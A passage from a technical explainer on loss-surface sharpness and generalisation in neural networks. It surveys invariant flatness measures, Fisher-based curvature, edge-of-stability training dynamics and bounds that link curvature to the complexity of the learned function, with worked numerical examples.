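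The proof doesn't cover changes that add to the weights. A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding 10 to every output bias therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes and a predicted probability of ½ for each, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is ¼. The two biases then contribute 0 to the sum above if both are 0, and 50 if both are 10.

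Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying a classifier's last layer by 2 changes its probabilities but not which class it ranks first. We can remove this dependence by dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, apply a similar idea to one chosen layer. They write the network as g(wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the vector of features that enter the layer, w is the layer's weight matrix and g is the rest of the network. Relative flatness is

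κ = Σₛ,ₛ′ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ · Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′),

where wₛ is the row of weights into neuron s, and Hₛ,ₛ′ contains the second derivatives that involve one weight from row s and one from row s′. Despite the name, κ is large when the minimum is sharp.

The formula comes from the identity (w + wA)φ = w(φ + Aφ), which holds for any matrix A. Changing the weights in proportion to themselves has the same effect as changing the features in proportion to themselves, so curvature in the weights can be turned into sensitivity to the features. If we write out the traces, κ becomes

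the average over examples of ‖φ(x)‖² × the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature.

If the chosen layer is the first, the features are the inputs. Then κ depends only on the training data and on how the loss responds to small changes in the training inputs, so changing the weights without changing the function leaves κ the same. It measures how rough the function is near the training data. In linear regression, for example, Petzka and colleagues show that κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the squared steepness of the fitted function.

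At a later layer, κ also depends on how the network scales its features. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two features and the loss is half the squared error. Both features equal 1 on the only example, and both weights are 0.5, so κ = 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises κ to 101 × 0.2525 = 25.5. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training sample.

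### The Fisher-Rao norm

The *Fisher information matrix* F measures how much a model's predicted distribution changes when the weights change slightly. To compute it, take the gradient g of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, and average the matrix ggᵀ over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. For a small change u in the weights, uᵀFu is large if the change affects the predictions strongly. The *Fisher-Rao norm*, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts the weight vector θ itself in the place of u:

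‖θ‖²_FR = θᵀFθ.

In a ReLU network with K layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by cᴷ. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 shows that the inner product of the weights θ with the gradient of any output is K times that output. For a classifier, the squared norm θᵀFθ is therefore K² times the variance of the outputs across the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities and averaged over the inputs. This quantity depends on the weights only through the outputs, so any two settings of the weights in such a network that give the same function have the same norm.

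But this also means two functions with the same outputs on the chosen inputs have the same norm, however rough one of them is between those inputs. The norm also depends on the network's confidence. The variance is 0.43 if the network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9, and 0.008 if that probability is 0.9999.

Some changes of coordinates still alter the norm. In the two-weight network, the norm is 4 at (1, 1) if we treat squared error as the log-loss of a Gaussian prediction with variance 1. If we use the logarithms of the weights as coordinates, the same point becomes (0, 0) and the norm is 0.

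### Comparing the curvatures within a layer

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, use only the ratios between the curvatures within a layer, which rescaling the whole layer leaves unchanged. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by the sum of them all, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and define

Rényi sharpness = −[1/(1 − α)] · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α.

The parameter α can be any positive number except 1 and sets how strongly the largest eigenvalues count. For α = 2 the formula reduces to log Σpᵢ². Eigenvalues of 8 and 2 give −0.39, and two equal eigenvalues give −0.69, the lowest value possible for two eigenvalues.

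Rescaling one neuron can change this value. If a layer has two weights that feed different neurons, each with curvature 1 and no mixed curvature, halving one weight and doubling its neuron's outgoing weights changes the curvatures to 4 and 1. The sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.39, although the network computes the same function. The measure also discards the overall size of the curvature, so eigenvalues of 8,000 and 2,000 give the same result as 8 and 2.

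### Why attention has more symmetries than a ReLU layer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain *attention* layers, in which each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) collects information from the others. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives the formula for one unit of such a layer, called a head:

softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √r) · XW_V W_O.

The rows of X are the tokens, the four matrices W are weights, and r is the number of columns of W_Q and W_K. The output depends on the weights only through the two products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. For any invertible r × r matrix A, replacing W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the first product unchanged. Similarly, we can use a second invertible matrix to change W_V and W_O without changing their product.

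A ReLU layer allows much less, because the ReLU sits between the two weight matrices. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes two basic symmetries for networks with one hidden ReLU layer: reordering the units, and rescaling each unit separately, which gives one free number per unit. In attention, nothing sits between W_Q and W_K, so we can mix the columns as well as scale them. With r = 64, each product has 4,096 free numbers, whereas scaling alone would give 64. If a layer has a single head and all four matrices are d × d, the two invertible matrices have 2d² entries, half as many as the layer's 4d² weights. With 12 heads and a width of 768, the ratio is 1 to 24.

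da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that this is why adaptive sharpness works poorly for transformers. A very small case shows the problem. Suppose each token is a single number, so that W_Q and W_K are rows q and k of two weights each, and let the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². With q = k = (1, 0), the adaptive sum ΣHᵢᵢwᵢ² is 2. With q = (11, −10) and k = (1, 1), the product q·k is still 1, but the sum is 2 × (121 + 100) = 442. The invertible matrix with rows (11, −10) and (−1, 1) turns the first pair into the second. So adaptive sharpness can be as arbitrary in an attention layer as the plain Hessian is in a ReLU layer.

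Their alternative, *geodesic sharpness*, treats all the weights that a given family of symmetries connects as a single point. It needs a *metric*, a rule for the length of a small change in the weights, that gives the same lengths at equivalent weights. A *geodesic* is the counterpart of a straight line under that metric. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss that one can reach along geodesics of length at most ρ:

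S(w) = max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ of L(exp_w(ξ)) − L(w).

Here ξ is the starting direction and length of a geodesic, excluding movement between equivalent weights, and exp_w(ξ) is the geodesic's endpoint. In the two-weight network, one suitable metric defines the squared length of a small change as (dw₁/w₁)² + (dw₂/w₂)². Its geodesics change w₁ to w₁eᵃ, while adaptive sharpness uses the first-order approximation, w₁(1 + a). Da Silva and colleagues report that, on image and text transformers, this measure correlates more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they knew of. They found that the higher-order terms were crucial to this correlation.

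However, the symmetries do not determine the metric, because rescaling also leaves (w₂dw₁)² + (w₁dw₂)² unchanged. If the network has learned the function c·max(x, 0), so that w₁w₂ = c, the non-zero curvature of the loss is 2c² under the first metric and 2 under the second. A function with slope 3 is therefore nine times as sharp as a function with slope 1 under the first metric, but equally sharp under the second. Invariance guarantees only that equivalent weights get the same sharpness, so comparing different functions still depends on which metric we choose.

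### Measuring curvature against the Fisher matrix

Kristiadi and colleagues also explain how to make curvature independent of the coordinates. Their change from w to u = 3w lowers every Hessian eigenvalue of the loss Σwᵢ² from 2 to 2/9, but the two values rely on different definitions of length. The squared length of a vector is Σwᵢ² in the old coordinates and Σuᵢ² in the new ones. If we keep the original definition, the squared length in the new coordinates is Σuᵢ²/9, and the curvature relative to it is (2/9)/(1/9) = 2, as before. In general, if we transform the metric's matrix G along with the Hessian H at a minimum, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in all coordinates.

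This resolves the objection about coordinates but not the one about rescaling, because rescaling moves the network to different weights. If the metric is ordinary length in w, the traces at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are 2 and 100.01 in any coordinates. To give the two points the same curvature, the metric must differ between them in a way that offsets the rescaling.

The Fisher matrix seems a natural choice, since it depends on the weights only through the predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H) and proves that smooth reparameterisations that preserve the function cannot change it.

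Their proof assumes that F has an inverse, but F has none in networks with a rescaling symmetry, which are the networks Dinh and colleagues' objection concerns. Moving the weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 changes no prediction, so F assigns length zero to that direction.

The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of F. But this adds a multiple of the Euclidean metric on the current weights, so the result depends on the coordinates again. In the two-weight network, F equals H at every minimum, and the damped trace is h/(h + λ), where h = w₁² + w₂². For λ = 1, it is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* handles the same degeneracy in attention with the Euclidean metric on the weights, which also depends on the choice of coordinates.

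Even in directions where F causes no trouble, dividing by it removes most of the information. Differentiating log p twice gives

−∇² log p = (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ − ∇²p / p.

When we average over labels drawn from the model's predictions, the last term becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the real labels follow the predicted probabilities, the left side averages to the Hessian of the expected log-loss and the first term on the right averages to F. Then H = F, so the curvature relative to F is exactly 1 in every non-degenerate direction, and the trace is just the number of those directions.

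The simplest example is a model of a biased coin whose only weight is the log-odds of heads. The curvature is 0.21 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and 0.0099 for one that does so 99% of the time. The Fisher matrix has the same two values, so the ratio of the curvature to the Fisher matrix is 1 for both coins. The number of non-degenerate directions may still be useful as a count of effective parameters, but under these conditions the rank of the Hessian already gives that number.

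A model never matches the data exactly on a finite training set. But for cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton term of the training Hessian equals the Fisher matrix on the training inputs at any weights, so only the residual term can make the ratio differ from 1.

Ahmed and colleagues estimate the measure from the diagonal entries of F and H, with damping, and acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. For networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), it rises from 388 with batches of 32 to 71,656 with batches of 512, while test accuracy falls from 98.5% to 97.7%. But the plain Hessian trace also rises, from 0.8 to 143.7. The new measure is about 500 times the plain trace in all their digit experiments, so it ranks these networks almost exactly as the plain trace does. A damping constant much larger than most Fisher entries would produce this nearly constant ratio.

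The table shows how the exact versions of these measures respond to changes that leave the function the same.

| Measure | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one neuron | Mixing within attention | Non-linear change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Relative flatness, last layer | Same | Same, if features are first divided by their spread | Same | Changes |
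| Fisher-Rao norm | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Rényi sharpness, one layer | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Geodesic sharpness, with the symmetry built in | Same | Same | Same | Same, if the metric is transformed too |
| tr(F⁻¹H) | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Same, where F has an inverse |

### Do these measures predict generalisation?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks than earlier studies used. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and always measured sharpness on the same training images without augmentation.

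One test used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on the ImageNet photographs with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth (randomly skipping layers during training). The correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with and without the correction for output scale. Other tests used pretrained image and language models that were then fine-tuned. Overall, sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution.

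These results are strong evidence against adaptive sharpness as a general predictor of test error, but they don't rule out a measure that handles attention properly. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered the scaling of W_Q against W_K but not the mixing of their columns. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that this omission explains the weak correlations, and their results with geodesic sharpness support that explanation.

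The evidence for measures designed to ignore reparameterisation comes mostly from smaller networks. Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5 on CIFAR-10 to 110 different minima by varying the initialisation, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the Hessian trace, the weight norm or the best flatness measure from Jiang and colleagues' large comparison. Invariance alone does not make a measure a good predictor, since the Fisher-Rao norm correlated least even though it was the only one of the four alternatives that rescaling could not change.

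Petzka and colleagues also explain when relative flatness should predict the generalisation gap. They assume that the network's features are representative of the data, and that the correct label stays the same in a small neighbourhood of each training example's features. The average rise in loss over that neighbourhood is then approximately proportional to κ, and this rise approximates the generalisation gap. They tested the label condition on artificial data with two classes, sampling 100 datasets of 500 points at each of several distances between the classes. The correlation between flatness and the gap weakened as the classes moved closer together, and disappeared when the labels were no longer locally constant.

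Their formal bound on the gap is much weaker than one would expect from this explanation. With n examples and m features, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(4+m)). For 50,000 examples and 100 features, that factor is still 0.81. They note that real data may behave much better than this worst case.

Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness outperforms the Hessian trace, the Fisher-Rao norm and adaptive sharpness. They trained two residual networks and a small vision transformer on standard image datasets, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. However, they tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which favours their measure. They gave adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by searching over 13 values of ρ. They had also predicted, from the shape of the layer's eigenvalue spectrum, whether the best α would be above or below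 1, and were right in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, so the choice of α was not entirely arbitrary.

They also trained networks with a penalty based on Rényi sharpness. With this penalty, a residual network reached 63.3% test accuracy on the TinyImageNet dataset, compared with 59.6% for ordinary training and 60.7% for *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small region around the current weights. But the penalty replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, so the gain may not come from lower Rényi sharpness.

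### Sharper networks that generalise better

A measure could describe the learned function correctly and still fail to predict the generalisation gap. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested this by controlling how complicated the function had to be. They trained networks on artificial two-class problems and moved the classes closer together, which required a tighter boundary. The minima could become sharper even when the networks classified new data perfectly. Networks needed more training to learn the tighter boundaries.

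This fits Petzka and colleagues' condition. If the true boundary passes close to a training example, the correct function has to change quickly there, and the loss will be sensitive to small changes in the features. A flatter network could have the boundary in the wrong place. High sharpness here reflects how steeply the function changes near the data and is not a sign of overfitting.

Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained residual networks, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. They compared ordinary training with training that used weight decay, data augmentation or SAM, with matched random seeds. They measured sharpness using the Fisher-Rao norm, relative flatness at the last layer, and the average change in loss over 100 random perturbations of the weights. The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima than the ordinary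 ones, yet they generalised better. Their predictions were also more robust to corrupted images and more consistent between training runs, and their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Even SAM, which was designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima than ordinary training did.

For residual and VGG networks on CIFAR-10, flatter minima tended to have smaller generalisation gaps among the networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation between flatness and generalisation in one group of networks can therefore disappear or reverse when we pool several groups, which may be one reason earlier studies disagree.

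Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the regularised networks are sharper because they have learned more complex functions. The artificial problems support such a link, since the experimenters controlled the boundary directly in those problems. In the image experiments, they had no separate measure of the function's complexity, so greater complexity is only one possible explanation. Lower confidence is another. Weight decay and augmentation tend to make a network less certain about its training examples, and in the two-class calculation above, the squared Fisher-Rao norm was about fifty times as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.9999. Relative flatness at the last layer depends on the predicted probabilities in a similar way. Both measures could therefore rise without the boundary between the classes becoming more complicated.

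## How prediction confidence and learning rate set the curvature

Making a network's predictions less confident is enough to raise the curvature of the loss. The learning rate, the number η that multiplies the gradient at each training step, also affects the curvature, because gradient descent can't settle where the loss curves too sharply for the size of its steps. Both effects can occur without the learned function becoming simpler or more complicated.

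### Confident predictions flatten the loss

A two-class classifier can output a single number z, called the *logit*, and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the first class. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its curvature, the second derivative with respect to z, is p(1 − p). The curvature is 0.105 at a logit of 2, where p is 0.88, and 0.000045 at a logit of 10, where p is 0.99995. Multiplying every logit by 5 therefore cuts the curvature about 2,300-fold for an example that starts at a logit of 2, but it doesn't change any predicted class, because a positive factor can't change the sign of a logit.

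Unlike rescaling, this changes the function, because the probabilities change. If the network wrongly gave a new example a logit of −2, the loss on that example rises from 2.1 to 10. But the boundary between the classes doesn't move, so the network hasn't learned a simpler rule for telling them apart. Although the loss is flatter, the function is more complex by the roughness measure, because the probability now changes five times as steeply where an input crosses the boundary.

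The factor p(1 − p) enters the Hessian through the Gauss-Newton term, which multiplies it by products of the logit's derivatives with respect to the weights. Those derivatives may grow as p(1 − p) shrinks. In the network w₂·relu(w₁x) with x = 1, the derivatives are w₂ and w₁, and the trace of the Hessian is p(1 − p)(w₁² + w₂²). Changing the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 10) raises the logit from 2 to 10 and the sum of squares from 5 to 101. The factor p(1 − p) falls about 2,300-fold, but the trace falls only about 115-fold, from 0.525 to 0.0046.

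Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network to tell airplanes from cars. Late in training, the logits kept moving towards the correct classes. The part of the Gauss-Newton term that comes from the output derivatives also kept growing, so the outputs were becoming more sensitive to the weights. But the second derivative of the loss, p(1 − p), fell fast enough to reduce the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Squared error has a constant second derivative, so the eigenvalue cannot drop late in training for this reason.

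### Without a finite minimum, sharpness depends on when training stops

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. For a correctly classified example with a large logit z, the loss and its second derivative are both close to e^(−z), so both approach zero as z grows.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that the same happens in deep networks, because the output derivatives grow only polynomially in the weights while the loss shrinks exponentially. It illustrates this with a linear network that has one weight in each of three layers. If all three weights equal w and the loss is e^(−w³), the trace of the Hessian is 3w⁴e^(−w³). This is 1.1 at w = 1, 0.016 at w = 2 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at w = 3.

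A difference in sharpness between two classifiers therefore partly reflects how long each was trained. Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by stopping every network at the same cross-entropy. Stopping after a fixed number of passes through the data or at a fixed accuracy doesn't have the same effect. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) describes an attempt to find the best epoch in a training run by choosing the one where the largest eigenvalue was smallest. In one case this selected epoch 1,000, where test accuracy was 55.4%, although it had been 56.9% at epoch 300. Growing confidence would produce such a result, but other causes could too.

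### Weight decay can make a network sharper

Granziol was not convinced by the rescaling objection. He points out that rescaling changes the gradient as arbitrarily as it changes the Hessian, yet gradient descent works well. He used weight decay (L2 regularisation) to test whether flatness fails to predict generalisation in networks that ordinary training produces. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which should limit prediction confidence and so raise the curvature, but it usually improves generalisation.

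He trained several kinds of network with and without it. The Frobenius norm in the table combines the squares of all the eigenvalues.

| Network and data | Validation accuracy, without and with weight decay | Hessian measure, without and with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48%, 94.08% | Largest eigenvalue: 12.26, 15.84 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4%, 96.7% | Frobenius norm: 0.12, 0.16 |
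| Residual network (PreResNet-164), CIFAR-100 | 73.12%, 77.36% | Frobenius norm: 0.00005, 0.003 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | More than 5 points higher with weight decay | Frobenius norm: 0.00000023, 0.0001 |

The networks with weight decay were sharper in every case and generalised better. The difference in sharpness was very large for the two residual networks, but confidence may not explain all of it. Both contain batch normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them, so shrinking those weights raises their curvature without changing the function. The measured sharpness also depends on which statistics these layers use. The largest eigenvalue of the wide network was almost 30 times higher with weight decay when the layers used statistics from the current batch, and nearly 1,000 times higher when they used the fixed averages meant for prediction.

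Logistic regression is the clearest case, though it shows the smallest effect. It has no normalisation layers and no hidden layers to rescale, and its loss is convex, so there are no separate basins. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which in logistic regression are the slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels. It therefore made the function smoother while the Hessian grew, which is evidence about complexity in the sense of roughness as well as about generalisation.

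Granziol also compared two optimisers on CIFAR-100. Gadam, a variant of Adam that averages the weights over time, reached better validation accuracy than SGD even though its largest Hessian eigenvalue was almost 40 times as high. The difference in eigenvalues need not come from confidence, however, because Gadam's learning rate was 0.0005 and SGD's was 0.1. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already found a similar pattern. Larger batches gave larger eigenvalues in ordinary training, as Keskar and colleagues would predict, but regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than unregularised ones and still generalised better.

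However, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue in smooth networks and reports an association between that bound and test performance. The bound was low at about 90% of the many points tested where training had settled. The outliers with a high bound had badly distorted boundaries between classes. An extreme eigenvalue may well be a sign of a poor solution. This is compatible with Granziol's results, which concern the ranking of networks that all work reasonably well.

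### Why the learning rate limits the curvature

Suppose the loss is ½λx², with curvature λ and its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent replaces x by x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. Repeated steps shrink x only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means

λ < 2/η.

Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. In several dimensions, the same calculation applies along each principal direction of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent is stable. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 8 and 2, a learning rate of 0.2 multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.6 at each step, so the error shrinks toward zero. A learning rate of 0.3 multiplies it by −1.4. After ten steps, the error in the steep direction is 29 times as large, even though the error in the shallow direction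 has almost vanished.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. With momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, Cohen and colleagues give limits of (2 + 2β)/η for the Polyak form and (2 + 2β)/[(1 + 2β)η] for the Nesterov form. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue, in their usage) tends to rise during training until it reaches roughly the limit of 2/η, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this regime the *edge of stability* and found it in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text, with squared error and with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness often falls again at the end of training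 because the predictions become more confident.

To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they trained a network with a sharpness limit of 200 for 6,000 steps, then reduced the learning rate to raise the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit.

The learning rate can change the sharpness of the same architecture on the same data by a factor of up to about 180. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps too small for the limit to matter, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At the practical learning rate of 0.16, the limit is 12.5. Avoiding the limit would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a rate of 0.16.

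A sharpness of 200 in a network trained at η = 0.01 may therefore reflect only the learning rate, which we already knew. But in shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise too little to reach the limit, and its value then depends on the network and the task.

### Why training does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent above the limit would diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain what happens in real networks by adding one more term to the Taylor expansion, as Damian and others had done before. Suppose the weights swing back and forth around a central point along the steepest direction u, and let x be their current displacement. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

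∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

with L, S and u taken at the central point. The middle term drives the swinging and averages to zero, since x keeps changing sign. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative. Each step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and it does so more strongly as the swings grow. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

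Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path, the *central flow*:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

Here σ² is the average of x². Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, σ² must have the value at which the last term cancels the tendency to sharpen. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, this equation predicted the size of the swings and the path of the weights over thousands of steps. The equation does not explain why the sharpness rises.

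Other work has proved parts of this picture in very small models. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and shows why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends such proofs to a wider class of losses that depend on the product of two weights, including two-class cross-entropy, and calculates the final sharpness.

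With small random batches, which most practitioners use, the sharpness of the full training loss stays below 2/η, and both larger learning rates and smaller batches reduce it. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), what settles at 2/η is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, as Andreyev and Beneventano had found. The paper proposes a mechanism that keeps the full-loss sharpness lower. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) keeps the largest Hessian eigenvalue as its measure and adds a correction to the limit that depends on the optimiser. So the low sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured after small-batch training may partly reflect the limit that noisy steps place on curvature, regardless of what function the network learned.

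### Lower sharpness without better generalisation

If low sharpness caused good generalisation, reducing it by any ordinary means should help. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this by changing training in several ways. They used VGG networks on CIFAR-10, except in the dropout test, which used a small fully connected network on images of clothing. They stopped training at 99% training accuracy.

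| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, large batches | Falls | No gain, sometimes a loss |
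| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, at high learning rates | Little change | Rises |

With batches of 5,000, the largest eigenvalue was close to 2/η, as expected from the stability limit. Some small-batch and large-batch networks had similar largest eigenvalues but clearly different test accuracy, so the largest eigenvalue did not distinguish between the different functions they had learned.

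Kaur and colleagues caution that their results cover only the largest eigenvalue and may not hold for the trace. Architecture also mattered. In VGG networks with batch normalisation, higher learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation improved accuracy even with large batches. Networks can reach 99% accuracy with different degrees of confidence, so some of the changes in the eigenvalue may come from confidence.

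### The learning rate also changes what the network learns

The learning rate can change what a network learns, as well as its measured sharpness. While sharpness is below the 2/η limit, gradient descent often follows nearly the same path through weight space at any learning rate, only faster or slower. At the edge of stability it leaves that path, because the weights must avoid regions that are too sharp. A network trained with large steps can therefore learn a different function. For some simple networks, theorems use the 2/η limit to bound that function.

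Wang and Roberts provide evidence that the difference matters. They used full-batch gradient descent, which removes the noise of random batches, and trained every network until it fitted more than 99.99% of the training examples. On small subsets of two image datasets, validation accuracy hardly changed with the learning rate below the stability limit, but improved above it. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a small VGG network reached 67.1% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 73.6% at 3.2, and training diverged at 6.4. Their networks used a form of batch normalisation, so these results agree with what Kaur and colleagues saw in normalised networks.

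These results show that large steps can lead to functions that generalise better, but they don't show that lower sharpness is the reason, or that the functions are simpler. To separate sharpness from the learning rate, Wang and Roberts compared networks that shared a learning rate and differed only in their initial weights. With nine networks in each group, the result was inconclusive. More networks would be of limited help, because networks trained at the edge of stability with the same learning rate differ little in their largest eigenvalue.

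## When low curvature does limit how complex the function is

Rescaling can raise a network's sharpness without limit, but it can't lower it below a floor that depends on the function the network computes. A network at a flat minimum therefore can't compute a function whose floor is above the network's sharpness. For small ReLU networks trained with squared error, researchers have used this floor to prove limits on how much the learned function can bend. These limits weaken when the network has many inputs, and they can disappear with classification losses.

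### The floor in the two-weight network

Suppose we fit f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x) to the single example x = 1, y = a, with w₁ positive. At an exact fit, w₁w₂ = a, and the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂². Since (|w₁| − |w₂|)² is never negative,

w₁² + w₂² ≥ 2|w₁w₂| = 2|a|.

The two sides are equal when the weights have the same absolute value. For positive inputs, a is the slope of the function, so a trace of 2 means the slope is at most 1 in absolute value. A trace of 100.01 limits it only to about 50, and the weights (10, 0.1) have that trace with a slope of just 1.

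In this example the data determine the slope, so every minimum has the same floor. A larger network can usually fit its data with many different functions. If those functions have different floors, low sharpness rules out the ones whose floors are above it. The floor applies only to curvature measured in the ordinary weights, because a change of coordinates could still lower the curvature.

### A limit on how much the function bends

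*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) calculates such a floor for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and any number of neurons. It assumes that the network fits its training data exactly under squared error.

The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at *knots*. The second derivative f″ is zero along each piece and has a spike at each knot whose integral is the change in slope there. Integrating |f″| therefore adds up the sizes of the slope changes. If the slope goes from 1 to 3 and then to −1, the total is 2 + 4 = 6. This total measures complexity in the sense of roughness.

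Their theorem says that for every setting of the weights that computes f, the largest Hessian eigenvalue λ satisfies

λ ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx.

The function g gives each knot a weight that depends on where the knot lies among the training inputs. The weight g(x) is the smaller of two quantities, one for the inputs on each side of x. For the inputs to the right, the quantity is p²(m − x)√(1 + m²), where p is their share of all the inputs and m is their mean. For the inputs to the left, p and m are defined the same way, and x − m replaces m − x.

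For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g falls quickly towards the edges. The last column of the table shows the largest slope change that a sharpness of 20 allows for a function with only one knot.

| Position of the knot | g | Largest slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | About 55,000 |
| Outside the data | 0 | No limit |

Training is stable only if the sharpness λ is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20. Combined with the theorem, the stability limit gives ∫|f″|g ≤ 1/η − ½, so a larger learning rate forces the function to be smoother.

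### Why the bound holds

The proof applies the two-weight inequality to each neuron. When the network fits the training data exactly under squared error, the Hessian is the average over training examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient.

The bias added to the output has derivative 1 on every example, which accounts for the 1 in the bound. Now take a neuron with incoming weight w₁, outgoing weight w₂ and a knot at τ. Suppose it is active on a share p of the examples, whose inputs have mean m. Averaged over all examples, the output's derivatives with respect to the neuron's incoming weight, its bias and its outgoing weight are w₂pm, w₂p and w₁p(m − τ). The sum of their squares is

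w₂²p²(1 + m²) + w₁²p²(m − τ)² ≥ 2|w₁w₂| · p²|m − τ|√(1 + m²).

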